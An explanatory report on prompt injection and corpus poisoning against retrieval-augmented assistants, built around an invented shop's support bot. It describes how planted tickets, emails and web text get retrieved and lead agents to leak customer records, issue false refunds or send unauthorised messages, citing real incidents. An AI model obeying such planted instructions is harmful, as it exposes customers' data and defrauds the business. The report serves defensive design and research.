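# Prompt injection and guardrails for retrieval-augmented chat systems: tool allowlists, injection tests and citation checks

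## How a chat assistant that retrieves documents works, and where outsiders can write to it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions in which software fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents and gives them to a large language model along with the question. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a team at Facebook AI Research introduced RAG in 2020 because language models give plausible but false answers and their knowledge goes out of date. With RAG, a company can change its returns policy and have its chatbot quote the new version the same day, without retraining the model.

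Retrieval creates a security risk because anyone who can write to the documents can also get text into the model's input. *Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. A *guardrail* is any check, inside or around the system, that prevents or limits a harmful outcome. Some guardrails restrict what an assistant can do, for example by limiting it to a list of approved tools. Others check what it writes, for example by comparing an answer with the sources it cites.

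The running example in this report is an invented shop's support assistant. It searches the shop's help pages, past support tickets and incoming email, and it has four tools: `search_documents`, `read_customer_record`, `send_email` and `issue_refund`. The design is ordinary; OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* suggests giving a model tools that look up a user's account details and refund lost orders.

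### From documents to passages

Most of the work of retrieval happens before any customer asks a question. Software cuts each document into passages, often called chunks. Mu and colleagues note that a model can lose the main point of a very long passage, while a very short one may break a thought in half, so the size is a compromise. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's document search service, lists a default of 800 tokens per passage (a token is a word or a piece of one), with each passage overlapping the next by 400. A document of 2,000 tokens therefore yields four passages, and everything except its first and last 400 tokens appears in two of them. The search usually has two chances to retrieve a paragraph that an outsider inserts in the middle.

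A second model, the embedding model, then turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. An older file search tool from OpenAI uses 256 numbers per passage by default. The software stores the vectors in an index, along with each passage and the name of its source file.

When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the software looks for the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*. For a question q and a passage p,

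cosine(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

where q · p means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |q| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squares. The score is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths means that only direction counts.

Suppose each vector had two numbers, the first for how much a text concerns refunds and the second for how much it concerns delivery. The numbers in real embeddings don't have such clear labels. A customer asks when she will get her money back for a parcel that never came, and her question becomes (4, 3), a vector of length 5.

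| Passage | Vector | q · p | Product of lengths | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: help page on refund times | (12, 5) | 48 + 15 = 63 | 5 × 13 = 65 | 0.97 |
| B: past ticket about a lost parcel | (5, 12) | 20 + 36 = 56 | 5 × 13 = 65 | 0.86 |
| C: help page on delivery areas | (0, 5) | 0 + 15 = 15 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.60 |

*Top-K selection* keeps the K passages with the highest scores. If K is 2, the model receives passages A and B but not C. In practice K is larger. OpenAI's search returns up to 10 results by default, and a developer can raise that limit to 50 or set a minimum score.

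An example from OpenAI shows the advantage over matching words. It scores three sentences against a question about when people went to the moon. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 gets 65%, although it shares no words with the question. One that names Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon gets 43%, and one about eating a moon cake gets 28%. Ranking the sentences by shared words reverses this order.

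In the shop's example, a customer wrote much of passage B, but that doesn't affect its score. The score depends only on two vectors, so a stranger's text is ranked the same way as the shop's own, and an attacker can write text designed to rank highly. Many systems also rewrite the question, search by keyword, or pass the best candidates to a reranker, a model that compares them with the question more closely. These steps are also meant to improve relevance and don't check who wrote the text. A developer can label files and restrict a search to certain labels, such as one for staff-written pages, but then somebody has to record who wrote each page.

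### From passages to actions

The software now assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. It consists of the developer's instructions, the customer's messages, the retrieved passages, descriptions of the tools and any tool results. The model then produces either an answer or a *tool call*, a request for the surrounding software to run a named function with given arguments.

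The model cannot carry out the request itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it flatly: "The model never runs anything on its own." For tools that belong to the shop, the shop's own code receives the request, runs the function and sends back the result, and the model continues from there. The customer with the missing parcel might set off this sequence:

1. The model requests `search_documents` with a short query about refunds for lost parcels. The software runs the search and adds passages A and B to the context.
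2. The model requests `read_customer_record` with the customer's number. The software adds the record, which shows the order and its price.
3. The model requests `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount. The software makes the payment and adds a confirmation.
4. The model writes a reply to the customer and requests nothing further, which ends the loop.

Each result becomes part of what the model reads before its next step. By step 3, the decision to pay out money depends on a context that includes a previous customer's ticket and a record whose delivery notes the present customer may have typed. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the security weaknesses of such applications to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Why a model would obey a sentence in an old ticket also depends partly on its training, which is discussed later. The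 loop does give the shop one advantage, because ordinary code handles the request before any payment and can refuse it.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In *direct injection*, the user types unauthorised instructions into the chat. In *indirect injection*, the instructions arrive in a document, an email or a tool result, and the user may never see them. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), building on examples by Riley Goodside, but later credited the Twitter user @himbodhisattva with coining the term four months earlier. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form and demonstrated it on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

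NIST defines direct injection attacks as those by the system's primary user and indirect ones as those by a third party, and adds that in many indirect attacks the primary user is the person harmed. A shop can partly defend against direct injection by banning abusive customers, but a ban doesn't stop a third party who has never opened the chat.

One attack has features of both direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe a website that adds hidden instructions to any text a visitor copies from it. If the visitor pastes that text into a chatbot, the instructions arrive through the chat box, as in a direct injection, but the visitor is the victim. Greshake and colleagues classify this as indirect injection, which seems right if the distinction is meant to identify the attacker.

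A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get round the safety restrictions on what a model will produce. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this prompt injection. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside a model, while prompt injection targets an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. He says an attack is not prompt injection unless the application joins the two. NIST instead treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct attack. A single message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

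It helps the shop to ask whose rule the text breaks. A customer who tricks the assistant into explaining how to make a weapon has broken the model maker's rule, which is a jailbreak. If he talks it into a refund he is not owed, he has broken the shop's rule by direct injection. A stranger who plants text in a ticket so that the assistant emails out someone else's address next week has used indirect injection. The two injections may contain nothing that a safety filter would flag, because issuing refunds and sending emails are part of the assistant's job.

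### Who can write to the assistant, and who is harmed

An outsider's words can enter the context of the shop's assistant in five places. Two of them exist because this shop indexes product manuals and reviews from other companies' websites alongside its own help pages, and because it accepts attachments such as receipts and photographs of damaged goods.

| Entry point | Who can write there | Type of injection | Who is harmed |
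|---|---|---|---|
| Chat box | Any customer | Direct, unless the text comes from elsewhere | The shop, through false refunds; other customers, through leaked records |
| Incoming email | Anyone who has the address | Indirect | Customers whose records the assistant sends out; the shop |
| Tickets and web forms | Anyone who fills in the form | Indirect | Customers with records on file; staff who rely on the assistant's account of a ticket |
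| Web pages | Manufacturers, reviewers, anyone who gains control of a page | Indirect | The customer who asks a question and gets a false answer or a fraudulent link |
| File metadata (names, titles, author fields) | Whoever made the file | Indirect | Whoever later asks about the file; customers with records on file |

The most obvious place for an outsider to write to the assistant is the chat box, and the person typing is seldom the one harmed. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes how the security company's researchers used a simple injection to make an agent disclose several customers' records and commit financial fraud. Researchers from another firm, Zenity, built a replica of a McKinsey customer-service agent and connected it to a test copy of a customer database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that an injection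 made the replica disclose complete records and details of its internal tools. Microsoft has since confirmed that this particular injection no longer works.

Email is an easier route for an attacker, who needs only an address. Some assistants start work whenever a message reaches an inbox, so the sender does not have to wait for a customer to ask the right question. The Cloud Security Alliance published a walk-through of an attack on a support agent of this type. The attacker emailed the agent, got it to reveal the names of its internal files, and then tried to get the contents of one of them.

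Instructions planted in a ticket or form may take effect long after the attacker submits them. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) describes a flaw that Noma Security found in Salesforce's agent product. An outsider could put instructions in the description field of a public form for sales enquiries. When an employee later made a routine request for the agent to process the enquiry, those instructions took effect and could cause the agent to send customer data to the attacker. The flaw scored 9.4 on the industry's ten-point severity scale.

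Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another flaw in the same Salesforce product, also reachable through a public enquiry form, and one in Microsoft's Copilot, where text in a form could trigger actions that emailed customer data to an attacker. Both companies have patched the flaws. Researchers disclosed them, so they are good evidence that this route existed in products on sale, but we can learn little from them about how often anyone used it.

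Text in web pages and file metadata is harder to watch because people may not be able to see it. Greshake and colleagues found that hidden instructions on a web page still affected Bing Chat when it read the page from a browser sidebar. Similarly, a staff member who opens a customer's receipt sees the receipt, but the software that loads the file may also extract its title and author fields. Text in a file name needs even less hiding. OpenAI's search returns the source file's name with each result, and if the shop's code copies that name into the context so that the model can cite it, the model's input includes words chosen by whoever named the file.

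An assistant without tools for sending email or paying refunds can still do harm by repeating a false claim, leaving out a source or recommending a scam website. Greshake and colleagues warn that people may believe the assistant because it sounds authoritative and appears neutral. In the shop, a doctored product page could lead the assistant to direct customers to a fake repair service without changing any records.

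Unlike a chat message, which affects one conversation, a ticket stays in the index and can come up for every customer with a similar problem until someone removes it. OpenAI warns that search results may still include content from a deleted file for a short period.

Researchers have put more effort into attacking this store of documents than into protecting it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks and defences by the point at which each first acts. Of 64 studies of attacks, 42 involve corrupting the collection before any search takes place. Of 56 studies of defences, only four involve defences that act mainly at that point. These counts are a better guide to what researchers study than to what criminals do. Still, a shop that wants to keep bad text out of its index has little published work to draw on, and must rely on defences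 that act after the text is already there.

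## How a planted document comes to be retrieved

A malicious ticket or email can affect the model only if the search ranks it among the handful of passages that go into the context. Many tests of prompt injection skip this retrieval step by putting the malicious text straight into the context, or by having the user ask about the latest email when that email is the malicious one. Such tests can show how a model responds to a planted instruction, but not how often it would receive one. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured the retrieval step in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*.

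### Winning a place in the results

Chang and colleagues treat a planted text as two parts joined together. One part carries the instruction. The other is a short string of words that serves only to make the whole text resemble a question the attacker expects somebody to ask. The text reaches the model if

cosine(q, t + a) > s

where q is the question, t is the retrieval part, a is the instruction, and s is the score of the last genuine passage that would otherwise make the cut. In the shop's example, where K is 2, that passage is the old ticket about a lost parcel, so a planted text has to score more than 0.86.

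The attacker in this study can add one text to the collection and send texts to the embedding service, but cannot read the other documents or inspect the embedding model. The attacker develops the part of the planted text that gets it retrieved through repeated trials against that service.

The experiment used 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents. The researchers planted one text for each of 100 questions per collection and checked whether it appeared in the top five results. Texts containing only the instruction never appeared there, which is unsurprising because an order to ignore other sources has little in common with a question about medicine or finance. Adding a ten-token retrieval part raised the average retrieval rate to 94%.

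| Collection | Documents | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 36,000 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 11% | 80% | 100% |
| FiQA (finance) | 58,000 | 32% | 73% | 98% |
| TREC-COVID (research papers) | 171,000 | 0.4% | 8% | 88% |
| ArguAna (arguments) | 87,000 | 2% | 17% | 78% |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 8.8 million | 8% | 35% | 74% |
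| Average of all 11 | | 28% | 63% | 94% |

The paper's abstract reports near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models. This holds for most of the benchmarks, but on MS MARCO about a quarter of the planted texts missed the top five. The paper compares the eight embedding models only on FiQA, where all of them were vulnerable, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba.

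The attack's success depended on how well the genuine documents already matched the question. The size of the collection made no visible difference. On NFCorpus, where the attack always worked, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of about 0.64. On MS MARCO, the figure was about 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and as high as 0.82 where it failed. This suggests that the easiest questions to attack in the shop's system are those its own help pages answer badly.

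An attack costs about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's or Voyage's cheaper embedding model, and at most $0.76 with the most expensive model in the study. The attacker also has to guess which embedding model the target uses. Text prepared against a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family appeared in an OpenAI model's results only 10% of the time, while text prepared against that OpenAI model appeared in the other models' results 74% of the time on average.

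Guessing the customer's question may be easier. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents for each question and varied how many of the question's words the attacker knew. On 162 long scientific questions, knowing two random words got a planted document into the top ten 40% of the time, and knowing four did so 90% of the time. Some attackers don't try to guess a particular question. In 31 of the 64 attack studies counted by Xu and colleagues, the attacker doesn't know the targeted questions or records beforehand. Only two of the 56 defence studies address that case.

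### When a relevant document carries the order

The finding that a bare instruction is never retrieved may reassure a shop too much, because a customer can add an instruction to the end of a real complaint about a lost parcel. The complaint then makes the whole text relevant enough to be retrieved. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested something similar in product search. They took product pages that a system had ranked tenth, added one of seven kinds of injection to each, rebuilt the index and searched again. About 80% of the altered pages stayed in the top ten. Pages with plain orders to override the model's task did worst, because the added text diluted the page's subject, but 59% of them still stayed in the top ten.

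Chang and colleagues did not test hybrid search, a common method that combines keywords with a measure of meaning. Sung and colleagues found that a single document repeating the whole question reached the top ten results of a hybrid search for every question in one collection and for 89% of questions in another. Their hybrid used an older method of comparing meanings, but a modern embedding model did no better at keeping such documents out when they planted five.

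The other feature is the reranker. If it is a model that reads passages, planted instructions can influence it too. Yin and colleagues used a language model as the reranker, and it tended to promote the altered pages. With retrieval held fixed, adding the reranker raised the attacks' average success by 16.5 percentage points, and passing on only its top five results reduced it by 4.6 points. They chose a model already known to be highly vulnerable, so the increase might be smaller with a stronger one.

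### One email in an old mailbox

Chang and colleagues built an email assistant around a public archive from the energy company Enron to see what happens after retrieval. They picked one employee's mailbox and used a language model to write ten questions it could answer, such as how staff corrected errors in deals. For each question, they planted one email and had a user ask the assistant for a summary. The assistant usually rewrote the question before searching, but the search still returned the optimised email in at least 98% of cases. Repeating the question in the email also worked every time in most versions of the test, so a mailbox may be easier to attack than the large public collections.

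The most damaging planted instruction told the assistant to run a program that copied out a private login key. GPT-4o ran it in 80% of trials when several agents shared the work, but in only 2–4% when one agent did all of it. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code received only a request from another agent, not the email that prompted it. But another planted email got the single agent to send a fraudulent link to the user's contacts in more than 90% of trials.

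GPT-4o is now an old model, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how a current one would behave. The retrieval result should remain valid for longer, because it depends mainly on the embedding model and the mailbox.

### False facts that give no order

A planted passage can do harm without containing instructions for the model. In the attack that Zou, Geng and colleagues describe in *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker chooses a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. A language model then writes short, fluent passages that state the false answer as fact. Each passage must also resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it.

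The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 target questions, in collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The system retrieved five passages per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, it gave the attacker's answer 97%, 99% and 91% of the time, respectively. Seven other models, including GPT-4, gave similar results.

A false fact is easier to get retrieved than an instruction, because it is already about the subject of the question. When Zou and colleagues left out the text meant to help retrieval, the false passages still succeeded for 69%, 100% and 57% of the questions. These passages contain no instruction for a detector to find, and a model that repeats them is answering from the retrieved text, as its developer asked.

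These results are for old models without defences. *CamoDocs* (2026) reports that newer defences cut PoisonedRAG's success rate to between 6% and 63%. The strongest of them, TrustRAG, also removed 91% of the retrieved documents on one dataset when there was no attack, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%.

### Changing the question or filtering the results

Rewording each question before the search can weaken an attack whose planted text was prepared for the original wording. In Zou and colleagues' tests, it lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate from 97% to 87% on one collection and from 91% to 79% on another. Chang and colleagues found that it lowered their attack's retrieval rate by less than ten percentage points on most collections, though on TREC-COVID the rate fell to about 44%. When they prepared the planted text for several wordings, the attack recovered.

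They also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. On FiQA, planted texts averaged 154 and genuine ones 47, but a simple change to the planted texts lowered their average to 14, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would let them through. Masking ten random words in each document left retrieval at 100%. Masking the words that caused retrieval did help, but a defender has no reliable way to find them, and many are ordinary words such as "business".

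Sung and colleagues tried rejecting documents that contain nearly all the words of the question. This filter removed every document that repeated the whole question. It also halved the quality of ordinary search results on one of the two collections, because good documents often use the same words as the question. On the other collection, an attacker who used only four of the question's words still got through 78% of the time.

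### Who may write to the index

A shop can keep a register of approved documents and refuse to index anything else. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested this on a system that answers questions about building rules. The software checked each document's digital fingerprint against the register. This blocked every attack made through document passages, and no other layer of the defence worked as well. The attacks that still succeeded came through a second store, a graph of descriptions that the system had extracted from its documents. A shop that indexes summaries of its tickets could leave a similar gap.

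The register suits help pages, which staff write and can approve. It cannot distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine one, and every email is new. To admit only approved emails, a shop would need someone to read them all first, which is much of the work the assistant was meant to do.

Write controls also have to cover deletion. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which Microsoft's Copilot exposed the contents of a supposedly deleted confidential document. After deleting a planted ticket, the shop therefore needs to check that the search no longer returns it.

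### Whose access rights apply

Access rights limit which documents a search may return for a given user. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two common ways to enforce them. The software can label each passage with the people allowed to read it and filter on those labels, or keep a separate index for each group of readers. These checks work well for their intended purpose. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports that enforcing the rules inside the database cut leaks between organisations sharing a system from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

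That result concerns users who lack permission, but an attacker who emails an employee can exploit the employee's own permissions. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses a real case in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider sent an employee a crafted email, and the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information. Copilot's answer contained an image link with that information encoded in its address, and the employee's software loaded the image without a click. The employee was entitled to read everything Copilot had retrieved. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, fixed it and reported no known use against customers.

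*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which an assistant drafting a reply retrieves only what every recipient may read, unless the user explicitly agrees to share more. A human check on the draft may fail, as the paper's example shows. A hidden instruction directs the assistant to look up a project's revenue and suggest a meeting on the matching day of the month. The employee sees a date that looks harmless and sends the reply. The proposed rule would keep the revenue figure out of the assistant's context.

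Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft argue for the rule but don't measure how well it works against attacks. It would suit the shop in one respect, because a reply to a customer could draw on public help pages and her own record but never on another customer's address. But it would also exclude most past tickets, which may contain the best answer to her problem. It would not prevent a false refund either, because the sender of a malicious email is allowed to read that email and the fraud needs no secret information.

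### Labels, separate indexes and limits per source

Unlike access rights, which depend on who is reading, a provenance label records who wrote a passage or where it came from. The building-rules paper cites a 2026 study by J. Liang and colleagues in which a simple credibility label worked better than any other defence they tried. Software can use such a label to exclude passages, or the model can use it to judge how far to trust them. Relying on the model's judgement is weaker, for reasons explained later. A label would also help little in the shop's inbox, because messages from honest and dishonest customers would carry the same label for outside text.

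The shop could also keep two indexes, one for pages its staff wrote and one for tickets, emails and outside websites. A question about refund rules would then search only the staff index, so no ticket could push the real policy out of the results. Such displacement happens in mixed collections. In one of Sung and colleagues' tests, the share of questions with at least one relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% to 55% after they planted five documents per question. But the zero-leak result above came from separating documents by who could read them, so it doesn't show how well separating them by who wrote them stops planted instructions. The shop also can't search only staff pages when a customer asks about a complaint she sent last week.

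A limit on the number of passages from one source should weaken attacks that rely on repetition. When Chang and colleagues repeated the PoisonedRAG attack with one planted passage per question, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B gave the false answer 58–64% of the time, compared with 96–98% in Zou and colleagues' tests of the same model with five. A limit of one passage per source might therefore prevent around a third of the successes, provided the attacker could not pose as several sources. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) states that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer, which seems too strong given the results with one passage.

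This is an estimate from attacks of different sizes, not a test of a limit. In the nearest direct test, Sung and colleagues used a reranker that favours variety, and planted documents appeared in the top ten as often as before. An attacker can also get round a limit on each sender by opening more email accounts, and the attack by Chang and colleagues needs only one passage. When the assistant is answering an incoming email, the software puts that email straight into the context, so the sender doesn't need it to be retrieved by a search.

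## How text in a document or a message takes over the assistant

Mu and colleagues point out that for an attack to work, the planted text must change the model's behavior after the search returns it. If the text contains an instruction, its effect depends on whether the model follows the instruction or treats it as information.

### Role markers and how text sounds

The model reads its whole context as a single sequence of tokens. The software inserts special tokens, called role markers, that label a stretch of text as the developer's instructions, the user's message, a tool result or the model's own earlier output. The shop's assistant retrieves passages with the `search_documents` tool, so the software labels them as tool results.

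*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how role markers developed. An early language model asked for the sum of two numbers might have continued with another such question instead of answering. Users got answers by typing labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" into their text. Model makers later replaced the typed labels with special tokens that users cannot insert, and added new roles as products needed them. Training teaches the model to follow text marked as the user's and to use text marked as a tool result only as information. The markers work only through this training, but models also learn to follow instructions anywhere in their input, which AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025) identifies as one cause of prompt injection.

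Ye and colleagues tested how much role markers affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from that activity. Because the text was always the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the marker. They then marked messages from real users as tool results. In four models, the classifier still gave a 76–88% probability that the text was a user's and never more than 20% that it was a tool result, so the marker alone did not determine the classifier's output.

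An agent is more likely to obey an order that it misreads in this way. In 1,000 trials, an agent summarised a web page that contained an order to send out a secret file. The researchers kept the order the same but varied the words around it, which sometimes stated that it came from the user. The agent obeyed in 2% of the group of trials where the classifier rated the order least like user text, and in 70% of the group where it rated the order most like user text. The surrounding words could also have influenced the agent in other ways, so these trials alone don't establish that the misreading caused the obedience.

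A second experiment gives better evidence. The planted text imitated the notes a model writes to itself while reasoning, and gave reasons for answering a request that the model would normally refuse. This worked 61% of the time, but only 10% when the researchers kept the argument and removed the style of a model's notes. Absurd reasons worked about as well as plausible ones.

The classifier results cover only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may separate the roles better. The shop's own instructions may have a similar weakness. Ye and colleagues found that the further text is from the start of the context, the less it registers as the developer's, and that adding developer markers later on made no difference.

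### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older problem called SQL injection. Many websites store their data in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's order page builds a command by pasting in whatever the customer types as an order number. A customer who types a piece of SQL instead could make the database return everybody's orders. Programmers can prevent this completely with a *parameterised query*, in which they send the database a command with an empty slot and supply the order number separately. The command's structure is already fixed, so the database treats anything in the slot as a value to look up.

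In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. A database handles commands and values differently, while a model processes all its text the same way, to predict the next token. Developers can mark some of the text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but the underlying technology doesn't make that distinction. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly calls role labels and warnings good practice but not a hard security boundary.

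Even a perfect slot would not give the shop what it wants, because an assistant often has a good reason to follow instructions in a document, whereas a database never has a good reason to run an order number as a command. The shop's help page may include an instruction to ask for a photograph before refunding damaged goods, and a customer's email may include a request to cancel an order. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a document could not act on either. Willison (2024) notes that OpenAI researchers made this point when they proposed ranking instructions by source. Under their proposal, a model should check whether a lower-ranking instruction supports or conflicts with the aims of a higher-ranking one. To do that, it has to judge what the shop would want, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

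*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a planted falsehood can corrupt an action as well as an answer if the agent copies a false value into a tool call. If a ticket gives somebody else's order number, the assistant may refund the wrong order. The SQL comparison does hold here, because a parameterised query will also look up a false order number.

David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program with special privileges that can be tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers should expect some attacks to succeed and limit what those attacks can do.

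### Whether training can make the distinction reliable enough

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and offer a proof that no defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention. Their first step concerns how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking at the model's internal vectors. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

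error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two groups of vectors are. It is 0 when the groups are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If TV were 0.98, even the best possible classifier would be wrong 1% of the time. The rest of the proof adds that untrusted text feeds into the same calculation that produces tool calls, and that training covers a finite number of examples while an attacker can reword a text without limit.

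The groups certainly overlap at the model's input, where the word "refund" has the same vector in the shop's instructions as in a stranger's ticket. But as the model processes the text, each vector comes to reflect the words around it, and Pant and colleagues assume without proving that the groups still overlap. Their definition of security requires that rewording an untrusted text without changing its meaning never changes the model's decisions about tools. This definition doesn't suit the shop well, because a model that carried out every planted order, however worded, would satisfy it. The proof is therefore better evidence that security can't be guaranteed than evidence of how often models follow planted orders. It does not cover systems in which separate software decides whether a tool call may go ahead, as the shop's own code could.

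Training a model to resist prompt injection can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams, which people manage without eliminating. The shop already accepts that a member of staff may fall for a fraudulent email, so it can judge a trained model by how rarely it follows an injected instruction.

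The strongest results for this view come from OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models while they learned to resist, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. The success rate of one kind of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning much as in the experiment by Ye and colleagues, fell from more than 95% against GPT-5.1 to below 10%. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary abilities, so the model had not become safer just by doing less.

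A post on the forum LessWrong, *Transformer architecture choice for resisting prompt*, gives the main objection. A network can learn to tell instructions from data, but being right 99.99% of the time is very different from being right every time when an attacker is looking for the exceptions. At a failure rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, someone who sent 2,000 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model might resist a whole family of similar attacks, or an attacker might learn from each failure. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from the same attacker that then tested it, and a different attacker might do better.

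Ye and colleagues think current training mostly teaches models to recognise known attacks, which would leave them open to each new kind until somebody trains against it. OpenAI's figures don't settle this, since a model could score well either by recognising GPT-Red's methods or by tracking where text came from. How reliable the shop's assistant needs to be depends on the action. The shop could afford one wrongful £30 refund in 2,000 attempts, but if the assistant emailed a customer's address to a stranger, the shop couldn't undo it.

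### From a planted ticket to a leaked record

Suppose a stranger filed a ticket last week about a lost parcel. Its final paragraph, written to look like a note from the shop's staff, describes a procedure in which the assistant sends lost-parcel reports and the customer's details to an outside address. Today a customer asks when she will be refunded for a parcel that never came.

1. The model requests `search_documents`. The planted ticket outranks the genuine one, and the software adds it to the context with the help page on refund times.
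2. The model requests `read_customer_record`. It would need the record in an honest conversation too, so this request looks normal.
3. The model requests `send_email`, with the stranger's address as the recipient and the customer's details in the body. The shop's code finds that the tool exists and the arguments have the right form, and it sends the email.
4. The software adds a confirmation to the context. The model then answers the customer's question correctly from the help page, and nothing in the chat shows her that a second message went out.

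The planted paragraph offers a procedure for the customer's problem, and the shop's general instructions may not cover lost parcels. The model can therefore follow the planted procedure while appearing to help her, without being told to abandon its task. The most useful place to stop the attack is step 3, where the shop's code could refuse to send a customer's details to an address that isn't hers.

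Other hijacks replace the user's task. In a test of its browser agent, OpenAI placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the email while working on this request, sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive and never wrote the reply. An automated attacker had found this attack, and OpenAI used it to train a more resistant version of the agent.

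### When a customer claims to be the manager

In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat instead of planting it in a document. A customer might write that he is the store manager, or that the system is being tested and the refund limit doesn't apply. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar example from the security company Barracuda, in which a message invoked a fake maintenance mode to make a support bot reveal its configuration.

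Separating instructions from data would not help here, because the customer's message is correctly labeled and the model is supposed to follow customers' requests. The customer may ask about his own order but has no authority to change the refund limit, and his own claim is the only evidence of who he is.

The shop's login system has better information about who the customer is. If the code behind `issue_refund` checks that the order belongs to the logged-in account and that the amount doesn't exceed the price, a customer can't get around either check by claiming to be the manager. But some of the shop's rules call for discretion, such as allowing a late refund when a customer has been ill. In those cases, a good liar can persuade the assistant, as he might persuade a new employee.

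### Four kinds of outcome

A hijack can end in four ways, whether it began in a ticket or in the chat box.

| Outcome | Example in the shop | What must follow before someone is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| False or slanted answer | The assistant recommends a bad product because a planted review praised it | The customer believes the answer and acts on it |
| Deceptive message or link shown to the user | The assistant asks the customer to confirm her card number on a fraudulent page | The customer follows the link or replies |
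| Private data sent out | The assistant emails a customer's address to a stranger | Nothing |
| Unauthorised tool action | The assistant refunds an order that arrived safely | Nothing |

Injected text can slant an answer without adding a false fact. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV instructing a recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Barracuda has since described a real case in which hidden text instructed a screening tool to rate the candidate ten out of ten. The recruiter sees an ordinary score and has no reason to look for the cause.

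The closest documented case to an unauthorised tool action in the shop involves an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, built by Andon Labs. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent, which was selling real goods. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

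The categories can overlap. When the shop's assistant emails a record to a stranger, it both leaks private data and takes an unauthorised tool action. The case belongs under private data because the leak is the main harm. EchoLeak showed that private data can also leak without any tool call, so removing `send_email` would not prevent every leak.

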